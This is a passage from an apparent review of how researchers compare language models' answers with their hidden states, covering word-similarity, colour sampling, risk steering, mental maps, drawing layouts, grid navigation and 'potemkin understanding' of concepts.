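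If answers were chosen at random, two cues would share about 74 answers in forced choice and about 0.03 in free association. Real associations overlap more than random ones, but many unrelated pairs of cues will still share no answers in free association. Their similarity is exactly zero, so the free-association data can't show that "cat" is closer to "drum" than to "violin", although the hidden states in the toy example do show this.

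This explanation fits another result from the study. Forced choice recovered 20 per cent of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states, and free association recovered 18 per cent. When Schiekiera and colleagues extended the comparison to the 200 nearest neighbours, forced choice rose to 29 per cent, but free association's score was highest for the nearest five. Free association evidently picks up a word's closest relations and misses the rest. Part of this weakness comes from the analysis, since compressing the free-association matrix to fewer dimensions improved the match.

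A list of options also helped in Pashby's kinship puzzles by making correct answers more likely. Choosing related words has no correct answer, but a list helps because it makes the model compare words it would never have mentioned. An open-ended answer, whether a few related words or a drawing, leaves out most of these comparisons.

### Which hidden states?

The 0.43 averages very different results, because the hidden state for "dog" depends on the layer and the surrounding text. Schiekiera and colleagues extracted it in four ways: from the instructions for each of the two tasks, from the question "What is the meaning of the word dog?", and by averaging over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word.

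The mean correlation with forced choice was 0.46 with the task instructions and 0.35 with the ordinary sentences. The best layer also moved, from about 30 per cent of the way up the network with the three short prompts to about 72 per cent with the sentences. The sentences probably mix different senses and topics. Across individual models, the mean ranged from 0.55 for Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with the sentences. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out more generally that such choices can change the similarity structure, and that the chosen measure isn't guaranteed in advance to be psychologically meaningful.

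All of this evidence is correlational. The consensus had the highest correlation of all, even though other models' hidden states play no part in producing this model's answers, so a high correlation is little evidence of a cause. Schiekiera and colleagues propose intervening on the hidden states as future work.

### Letting each answer determine the next question

Asking about every pair is impossible when the options form a continuum, as colours do. Adaptive methods instead use each answer to choose the next question. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, tried this with GPT-4 on the colours of six things, including lemons and eggshells. For lemons, for example, they gave GPT-4 two colour codes and asked which was the better match. They then replaced the rejected colour with a new one, usually similar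 to the chosen colour, and asked again.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution that one can't sample from directly. Here that distribution is p(x), the probability the model associates with colour x for a given object. The method works if the model prefers a new colour x′ to the current colour x with probability

A = p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x)).

If x′ is three times as probable as x, GPT-4 has to choose x′ three times out of four. Over many rounds, the chain then visits each colour in proportion to its probability.

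Zhu and colleagues compared the results with colours people chose, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Averaging their figures over the six objects gives 0.91 for MCMC and 0.96 both for asking GPT-4 for a colour code and for asking it whether random colours matched. A second adaptive method, in which GPT-4 filled in one missing number of the code at a time, scored 0.95. On this measure only MCMC did noticeably better, and not by much, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods did much better. All the distances are high partly because each chain spread 500 samples over 1,800 colour bins. Even a perfect match with people would not show that GPT-4's hidden states encode colours this way.

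The method also fails if the model doesn't choose with the required probabilities. A model that always picked the better colour would move the chain to the best colour and keep it there. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, examine a similar problem in a related procedure. The prompt gives a model the number of heads in 10 coin tosses, and the model predicts the number in 100 more. A program uses this prediction as the coin's bias, simulates 10 new tosses, and puts the result in the next prompt. If the model combines the evidence with its prior expectations and samples from the result, the chain settles on those expectations. An earlier study by Zhu and Griffiths found peaks at "always heads" and "always tails", as if the model expected every coin to be completely biased.

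Cui and Yu show that a model with no expectations about coins could produce the same peaks. Suppose it copies the observed share, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. Chance moves the number of heads up and down until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The expected number of heads never changes, so a chain that starts at 7 ends at "always heads" with a probability of 0.7. This result depends on the starting point, not on what the model expects of coins.

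They therefore started the chains from different values. GPT-4o mini's results changed with the starting point, as they would if it were copying. Two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, without peaks at both extremes. But GPT-4o always ended near "always heads", apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu don't interpret this as a belief about coins, so a chain can mislead even when its starting point doesn't affect the result.

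With an open-weight model, researchers can check answers collected adaptively by changing the model's hidden states. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and used MCMC to estimate how strongly it preferred each one. They fitted a regression that predicts these preferences from the model's hidden states and used its coefficients as a steering vector. Adding the vector made the model more likely to take a risk in four standard gambles, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on these choices.

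This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the researchers picked the best layer using the same four gambles. Steering affected the model's choices most at layer 39 of 42, but it affected ratings of how risky an activity is most at layer 8. The adaptive method was not essential, since a vector based on the prices the model said it would pay for the gambles also steered its choices.

### Similar answers with different internal structure

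Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared base and post-trained models with a method much like RSA. Their data were the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires covering 16 traits, such as loneliness, empathy and life satisfaction. These traits are correlated in people. For example, students who reported more negative feelings also tended to report more loneliness. Hsu and colleagues gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the others as that student would. They did this with 14 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

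They summarised the answers with a slope, which is 1 if the correlations between traits are as strong as in the students and above 1 if they are stronger. To examine the model's internal structure, they gave it profiles with very high or very low scores on one trait, had it reply to open questions, and took the difference between the average hidden states for the high and low profiles, which gave one direction per trait. They then correlated the similarities between these directions with the students' trait correlations. A probe on the hidden state just before each questionnaire answer gave a second slope.

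| Model | Slope of answers | Slope from probe | Match of trait directions (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 1.00 | 1.63 | −0.06 |
| Llama 8B post-trained | 1.35 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 14B base | 1.28 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 14B post-trained | 1.53 | 1.77 | 0.66 |

Both Qwen models exaggerate the human correlations, but the trait directions clearly resemble the human pattern only in the post-trained model. Hsu and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best match, but the post-trained model's match still reached 0.51 at a fixed depth. The probe slopes are nearly equal, so information about the traits can be decoded from both models. The size of the slopes is less informative, because the same probing procedure gave slopes of up to 1.56 on artificial data where the correct value was 1.

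The base model may produce its answers without organising the traits the way people's answers do. Or the method may have missed the structure, because the directions come from text the model wrote in character, and a base model may not stay in character when asked about its weekend. Steering could show whether the directions affect the questionnaire answers, but so far the evidence is mixed. In one run with the post-trained Llama 8B, which used directions from a regression, steering along one trait changed answers about others in a pattern that resembled the human correlations (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). With directions built by subtraction, like those in the table, the resemblance was weaker and could have been due to chance (r = 0.14, p = 0.22).

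## Constructing maps and layouts

Researchers can also build a map from many small answers. Unlike associations between words, a map has a correct version, so they can check whether each answer is right and whether the answers are consistent with each other.

### Land or water?

In August 2025, a blogger gave dozens of language models coordinates around the globe, asked whether each point was over land or water, and mapped the answers. Most of the maps have one point every two degrees, which takes 180 × 90 = 16,200 questions. The models answered each question separately, so they never saw the resulting map. The blogger converted the log probabilities of "Land" and "Water" into two probabilities that add up to 1. If "Land" has a log probability of −0.4 and "Water" −1.6 (invented numbers), the point gets a land probability of e^−0.4 / (e^−0.4 + e^−1.6) = 0.77. For models whose developers don't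 release these probabilities, such as Claude, the blogger usually asked each question four times and counted the answers.

The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, labelled everything as land. The 1.5-billion-parameter version put more land in the north-east than in the south-west, and the 7-billion-parameter version separated the Americas from Eurasia. Larger versions added rough shapes for Africa and South America. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B produced fairly sharp coastlines.

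In the smaller models' maps, the continents are smooth blobs, which suggests that these models treat nearby coordinates alike and fill in the points between those in their training data. Memorising only the coordinates of particular places would probably produce specks of land around cities. But one Qwen map also has a cross along the lines where latitude and longitude are the same number. The cross matches nothing in geography, so the answers also depend on how the coordinates look as text.

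Some readers objected that the models may have no map and may just be recalling coordinates, since their training data surely contain many from Wikipedia articles and geographical databases. The smooth shapes are evidence against pure recall. Still, a model could pass this test by interpolating between remembered points without being able to work out, say, the direction from Paris to Cairo. One reader proposed asking whether there is land or water a given distance north and east of Paris. Another proposed having the same models draw a world map and checking whether the drawings contain the same errors. Shared errors would be evidence that the models use a single map for both tasks.

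A bad map is also ambiguous evidence of what a model represents. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on code did much worse than the general version. This training may have damaged its knowledge of geography, or only changed how it answers such questions. People can also know the world map well but be poor at giving latitude and longitude.

Two years earlier, Gurnee and Tegmark had looked for geography in hidden states instead of answers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they gave Llama 2 models place names and trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes worked well on new places, and nonlinear probes did hardly better. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the training data, the predictions got worse but stayed above chance, so the probes had learned more than where each country is. The probes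 predict a position from a name, whereas the blogger asked what is at a given position. A model could do one without the other, and neither project tested whether both rely on the same information.

### Valid routes, impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model's answers fit a single map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch on these routes, written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

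Given new pairs of start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. Othello-GPT passed the same kinds of test.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that valid moves can be weak evidence that a model represents the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. It can make an illegal move only when a column is full. Valid turns on a street map are weak evidence for a similar reason, because many intersections allow the same turns and differ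 only in where those turns lead.

A better test therefore compares longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues sampled up to 30 of a model's continuations of one route and checked whether the model also gave every step a probability of at least 1 per cent after the other route. The random-walk model passed every time when they checked only one step ahead, but only half the time with full continuations. The shortest-route model passed 10 per cent of the time with full continuations. A single rejected continuation counts as a failure, but the Othello-GPT trained on random games still passed 98 per cent of the time.

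They also reconstructed the street map that the models' routes imply. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections in their real positions and no streets, then adds each real street that a route follows. To give the model the benefit of the doubt, it adds a false street only when the model turns where no real street exists. It considers the intersections within a set distance and connects the street to the one from which most of the model's next steps work. Each intersection can have only one street in any direction and a limited number in total.

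The map for the random-walk model still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. However, the algorithm produced the impossible map, and nobody found that map inside the network. The model may have no fixed street plan and may have learned only local patterns that mostly agree with the real one.

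In the last test, the model had to cope with detours. At each step, with a set probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
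| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 steps. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one, and roughly a third failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most routes that had one. Part of the reason may be that this model had never seen a route that left the best path. A driver with a map would find a new way from the new position. But coping with detours doesn't prove that a model has a coherent map, because the random-walk model coped well and its reconstructed map was also impossible.

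Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when large language models had to work out which of three people sat in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked with each set whether five further statements could still be true. In 79 per cent of cases, it gave different verdicts on at least one of the five. This figure makes the model look more inconsistent than it is, because one differing verdict is enough to count. A model that represented the seats correctly but misjudged one statement in ten at random would give different verdicts on 18 per cent of statements, and would therefore differ on at least one of five in 63 per cent of cases.

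### Composing a picture in code

People who judge a model by its drawings more often underestimate what it represents than overestimate it. One reader of the land-or-water post had earlier asked GPT-4 to draw Australia in code and got a crude box. A different prompt showed that the model could place features of the country roughly where they belong.

In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) tested the ability to compose a picture separately from the ability to write the code for it. They used eight open-weight models with 8 to 34 billion parameters, trained only on text and code. The models wrote short programs that draw shapes on a 24-by-24 pixel grid. In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and colour of every shape. In the layout task, it gave only a subject, such as a yellow sun with eight rays on a blue background, and the model had to arrange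 the parts itself.

All the models could translate, with 98 per cent of attempts passing, but the quality of their layouts varied much more. Two vision-language models scored the layout images from 0 to 5 and ranked the eight models in the same order. By the stricter judge's scores, GLM-4 32B averaged 3.57 and CodeLlama 34B only 1.75. CodeLlama's translations were nearly perfect, so its poor layouts don't come from a general inability to write the drawing code.

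Still, every model's average score was higher when it drew in SVG, a common format for vector graphics, with an overall gain of 0.37 points. Nedungadi and colleagues rendered the SVG pictures at the same coarse resolution, so sharper images don't explain the gain. The models have probably seen a lot of SVG in training but never this drawing tool. In a pilot test with two Qwen models, drawings of a bicycle, scissors and three other objects scored 0.731 out of 1 for overlap with the correct shapes, while drawings of eight other objects scored 1. The five objects needed unfilled outlines, which the tool could draw but the instructions didn't mention, so the models drew the handles of the scissors as solid discs. Someone who saw only the picture might have concluded that the models had the wrong idea of scissors.

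To find out what the models encode before they start drawing, Nedungadi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from 145 layout prompts. They divided the canvas into 36 cells and trained the probes to predict how often a model's drawings for a prompt put something in each cell. They averaged over drawings because one prompt allows many good pictures. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of regression on the words of the prompt. In all eight models, the hidden states predicted the layouts better than the words did, with an average gain in R² (the share of the variation that the probe predicts) of 0.164.

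This could be a plan for the picture, or just the layout that any model would choose for such a prompt. For two of the larger models, Nedungadi and colleagues therefore averaged the layouts of the other seven models and called this the shared part. What remained after subtracting it from the model's own average was the specific part. The table gives R² for each:

| Model | Part of layout | From prompt words | From hidden states |
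|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | Shared | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| GLM-4 32B | Specific | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Shared | 0.293 | 0.573 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Specific | −0.029 | −0.005 |

The probes found nothing specific to the model. This could mean that the model-specific part of the drawings is noise, which no probe could predict. To check, Nedungadi and colleagues split each model's drawings into two halves and tested how well one half predicted the other. This reliability ceiling was 0.883 for GLM-4 and 0.941 for Gemma 2, so each model's drawings have consistent features of their own that the probe failed to find. They conclude that the model determines these details while drawing. That is plausible, but a linear probe with 145 prompts could also miss information that the network encodes in another way.

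The shared part may not even be a plan. Suppose the hidden state encodes only that the prompt is about a flag. The probe has learned from other prompts how models usually arrange flags, so it could predict the layout before the model has worked one out. Word counts would predict the layout less well than a hidden state that captures the prompt's meaning.

Nedungadi and colleagues also interrupted the same two models after their first drawing command and added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with the shape moved. GLM-4 kept drawing when the picture should have been complete in 44 per cent of continuations with the shape in its original place, and in 85 per cent with the shape moved to an unused area. For Gemma 2, the figures were 2.5 and 41 per cent. What the models draw next therefore depends on what is already on the canvas. Nedungadi and colleagues take this as evidence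 against a fixed plan. But they also say that a model with a plan should treat a moved shape as an error to correct, and the extra drawing could be such a correction.

### Reading a diagram and drawing one

Models can also draw layouts out of ordinary text characters, which is known as ASCII art. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, used descriptions of up to eight objects, with statements such as that one object is above another. The models had to turn a description into a diagram, describe a finished diagram, and answer questions about two objects from the description alone:

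| Model | Relations drawn correctly (%) | Diagram described correctly (%) | Questions answered from text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 38.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.9 | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.0 | 59.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 | 58.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 | 85.8 |

Every model described diagrams better than it drew them. The first two columns aren't fully comparable because a drawing has to satisfy every relation in the text, while a model describing a diagram can choose which relations to mention. The question scores in the last column are more informative. More than half of the relations in GPT-OSS-20B's diagrams were wrong, even though it answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly and so could work out most of the relations. Each question concerned only two objects, but the model's answers should still have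 been far worse if its diagrams showed everything it could work out.

Drawing a diagram before answering didn't help the models. Qwen3-30B couldn't reliably draw a correct diagram, and its accuracy fell from 75.0 to 66.6 per cent when it had to draw one first. Its accuracy rose to 83.7 per cent when Huang and colleagues gave it a correct diagram along with the text.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of drawing diagrams, describing them, or both. They tested it on questions without any diagrams, from their own data set and from three older tests of spatial reasoning (accuracy in per cent):

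| Fine-tuning | Own questions | StepGame | bAbI task 19 | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 54.9 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Drawing | 82.2 | 64.8 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| Describing | 73.7 | 48.8 | 28.5 | 70.7 |
| Both | 82.7 | 63.3 | 38.4 | 75.5 |

Practice in drawing helped on all four tests, even though the model no longer drew anything. Huang and colleagues conclude that this practice gives the model a spatial understanding that carries over to other tasks. The gains on their own questions and StepGame support this, since practice in describing the same kind of diagram lowered both scores. On SpartQA, however, both kinds of practice raised the score by over 40 points, and describing helped slightly more than drawing. This suggests that the model had also been failing for some simpler reason, such as misunderstanding what kind of answer the test required. Huang and colleagues didn't examine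 the network's hidden states, so it is unclear whether training changed how the model represents space or how it uses what it already represented.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, compared answers with hidden states on similar questions. They gave models statements about which object is left of, above or behind another, and asked them to pick the relation between two objects that no statement compared directly. The models had to answer with a single token, without written reasoning. In English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 49 per cent of the time and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 4 per cent. Yet linear probes predicted the objects' relative position about equally well from both models' hidden states, with an R² of 0.37 for Qwen and 0.38 for Llama. Guessing would score much higher than 4 per cent, so Llama probably failed to answer in the required form.

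The probe scores are modest, and counting words such as "left" and "right" would predict part of the position. Another task, in which models had to follow a series of movements and give the final position, provides some causal evidence. Replacing middle-layer states with those from a different position shifted the answers towards that position. The same swap in the final layers had little effect, and the probes did worse there too. An and colleagues infer that the models don't preserve spatial information up to the answer. But the final layers may no longer require the position once the model has selected an option.

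### The map behind an agent's moves

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a map decoded from a model's hidden states with the model's actions. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, received a text picture of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, and had to move towards the goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. A probe took the coordinates of one cell and the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and predicted what was in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produced a map.

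A nonlinear probe classified around 70 per cent of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, it reached 75.7 per cent and a linear probe 39.1 per cent, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the network encodes the grid nonlinearly. The linear probe never had a fair chance, however. For each type of cell c, it computes a score

s_c(x, y) = w_c · h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c,

where h is the hidden state, x and y are the coordinates, and the other letters are learned weights. The type with the highest score wins. Since h is the same for every cell of a grid, each score is a flat plane over that grid, and each type can win only in one connected area with straight edges. This probe can't draw scattered walls, however the network encodes them. A separate linear probe for every cell, like those for the squares in Othello, would be a better test.

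The nonlinear map is blurred. It usually marks the right cells for the agent and the goal, but also several cells around them. The most likely cell for each is on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The probe's training may cause part of the blur, because Arghal and colleagues repeated the rarer cell types in the training data until all types were equally common. This encourages the probe to overuse the labels "agent" and "goal". The map also leaves out much of the detail about walls, which matters most in a maze.

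Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers suggest that many of these mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid, and that the model was still pursuing the goal.

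That is possible, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. There are only four moves, and often two of them are optimal, so some of the model's mistakes would be optimal even on an unrelated map. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did at every grid size. Arghal and colleagues got a better match when they allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions automatically makes more moves count as optimal.

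After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe became better at predicting the next move. The model may need the layout less once it has chosen a move. In preliminary patching experiments, replacing hidden states at a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had found the map, didn't change the moves. The moves changed only when Arghal and colleagues replaced the states at all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the move. The grid stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it directly and might not use the map that the probe found.

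## Explaining a concept and applying it

Someone who can define a haiku precisely can usually recognise one, so teachers accept a good definition as evidence that a student understands the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. But the models often failed to apply the concepts they had just defined. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

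### When a test made for people is valid for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to expose it. The same question is a valid test for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones.

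In the formal version, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that models can have. A keystone S is a minimal set of texts such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f\* on all of S but differs from it somewhere else.

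Keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h or, more weakly, if F_h contains every interpretation in F_l. However, the framework does not account for slips. A poet who knows what a haiku is but miscounts one syllable also has an f that differs from f\*.

### How often the models failed

The concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. For each concept, the models had to classify examples, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. This table gives the percentage of failures on concepts that a model had defined correctly. The rows for the three fields are averages over the seven models:

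| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The paper reports 0.55 for classifying because it doubles that error rate, so that guessing between two answers scores 1.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that broke it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Suppose, as an invented example, that the four lines end in "night", "sea", "light" and "shore". Lines two and four are supposed to rhyme, and a model can state that rule without knowing how any word sounds. To recognise the mistake, it has to compare "sea" with "shore", which are both already in the text. To avoid the mistake, it has to look back two lines for the word to match and find a rhyme that also completes the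 sentence. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. That seems too strong, since someone writing verse in a foreign language might know the rule, miss a rhyme and notice the mistake when reading the poem aloud.

They also had nine models write five valid and five invalid examples of each concept and then judge each one in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves in 11 per cent of cases on average, from under 2 per cent for o3-mini to 32 per cent for GPT-4o. (The paper doubles these figures too.)

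### The Generative AI Paradox

In an earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) found that models were better at producing answers than at recognising them. They started from the observation that people usually understand more than they can produce. They hypothesised that when a model matches people at generation on a task, people will still score higher on understanding, by a reasonably large margin.

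Two kinds of evaluation measured understanding. In selective evaluation, the model picks the right answer from a list, for a task in which it can also write an answer. In interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about something it has written. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said the story mentioned only one design.

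The selective tests used 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. On 10 of them, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on 7 this was true of both models. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate with both kinds of alternative.

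The two scores don't measure quite the same thing. Crowd workers accepted any suitable written answer, but when a model had to choose an answer, only one option was correct, so a model could do well at writing by giving safe answers. The comparison with people partly allows for this. In the interrogative tests, people answered questions about the models' texts better than the models did, but West and colleagues only assumed that people would be nearly perfect on their own writing. They also tested images, but Midjourney drew the pictures and other systems judged them, so those results can't show an inconsistency within one model.

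With facts, the gap can be reversed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models verify facts better than they produce them, though in its experiments with invented facts, this held only within a certain range of exposure during training. Models also described text diagrams better than they drew them. There seems to be no general rule about which ability comes first, and the gaps may have different causes.

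### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. They asked each model to produce something with a stated property, then asked the same model in a separate call whether the result had that property. The score, corrected for guessing, is (C − p) / (1 − p), where C is the rate of agreement and p is the rate that guessing would give.

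The models scored 0.89 on average when producing a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when producing an invalid one. Since p is one half for a yes-or-no judgment, these scores correspond to 94.5 and 83.5 per cent agreement. The models' judgments therefore contradicted their own answers for roughly one valid example in 18 and one invalid example in 6. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69, close to the average.

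The mean of 0.89 and 0.67 is 0.78, the same score as the 2025 contradiction rate of 11 per cent gives. So there is no sign that this kind of inconsistency has gone away, although the concepts and most of the models are different. The measure also seems to depend on the concepts and prompts, because GPT-4o, the least consistent model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests.

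A model's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In a medical comparison, the more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes in a set that physicians had confirmed. This pattern rests on differences between only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. A model that approved everything it wrote would also look very consistent on many tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

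These tests don't repeat the original comparison between defining and applying. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) comes closer, with questions about documents that give familiar words special meanings. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra rarely had trouble applying a definition given in the prompt. On a set of synthetic questions, adding a definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 70 to 97 per cent. Following a definition in the prompt is easier than applying one that the model has to recall, but the results suggest that applying definitions is not in itself these models' main weakness.

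Other gaps are harder to close. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models carry out a task with how well they can write down the set of acceptable answers. GPT-5.1 nearly closed this gap on simple numerical items and Claude Opus on simple algorithmic ones, but both still had a large gap on code.

### Objections and replies

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but not apply it may be failing as people often do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by simulating stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications. Success on ten further questions rose only modestly. A student who had merely memorised the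 definition would tend to fail such a keystone. But Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the tasks to people, and their only support for the claim that people would do better is selected examples of errors. The post's writer expects people to fail less often than the models did, which is plausible but unmeasured.

Another criticism in the post is that doubling the scores inflates the failures. For classification, 27.5 per cent is easier to interpret than 0.55. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing. The paper had not doubled those, so the models did fail 40 per cent of the time on those tasks.

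Doubling is harder to justify in the paper's second, automatic test. The models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, including some in which they had planted an error. The grade differed from the expected one in 31 per cent of cases, which the paper doubles to 0.62 and presents as a lower bound. Each disagreement shows that the model went wrong somewhere, but this supports only the undoubled 31 per cent. A model may also overlook a subtle error, as a proofreader might, without misunderstanding the concept.

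The most serious objection is that a model may fail because the task is demanding, not because it lacks the concept, and the results by field support this. Game theory was the field where the models classified best and generated worst. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9 per cent of the game theory examples but failed 63 per cent of the generation tasks. Some generation prompts asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, which requires careful search as well as the concept. Psychological biases showed the reverse pattern. If the models simply lacked certain concepts, the same fields should have been hard in both tasks. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the general point that one network can both generate and recognise, but the two uses still differ in what they require and how they fail.

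Task demands can't easily explain all the classification errors, since classifying needs only a yes or a no. Some may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answers about biases were majority votes by three psychologists on posts from Reddit. Others may come from a tendency to favour one answer, like the one Villuri and colleagues found with logical arguments. We can't tell how many errors come from this tendency, because the study recorded the models' answers but not their probabilities.

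### What models encode about rhyme

Researchers have looked inside some small models to study rhyme. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has only processed text. A linear probe on the model's word embeddings identified the right speech sounds for about 96 per cent of words, compared with 42 per cent for random vectors.

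They then asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and changed that word's vector E to

E + c(μ − ξ),

where ξ is the probe's direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength. With "leet", the predicted rhymes tended to switch from words with an "ee" sound to words with the vowel of "bet" as c increased. Activation patching also picked out one attention head in layer 12 that carries information about the word's sound to the point where the answer forms. Its effect was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the full effect, and the next strongest component reached 0.19. So this model has information about sound and uses it to rhyme.

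That information is incomplete, though. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme, using rhyming pairs with differently spelled endings. The best probes, on Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were right about 81 per cent of the time. When slashes between the letters forced the model to process each letter separately, the best result for Llama 3 8B rose to 85 per cent. The way tokens divide words therefore hides some of the sound. The control used random vectors, so it doesn't show how accurate a classifier could be from spelling alone.

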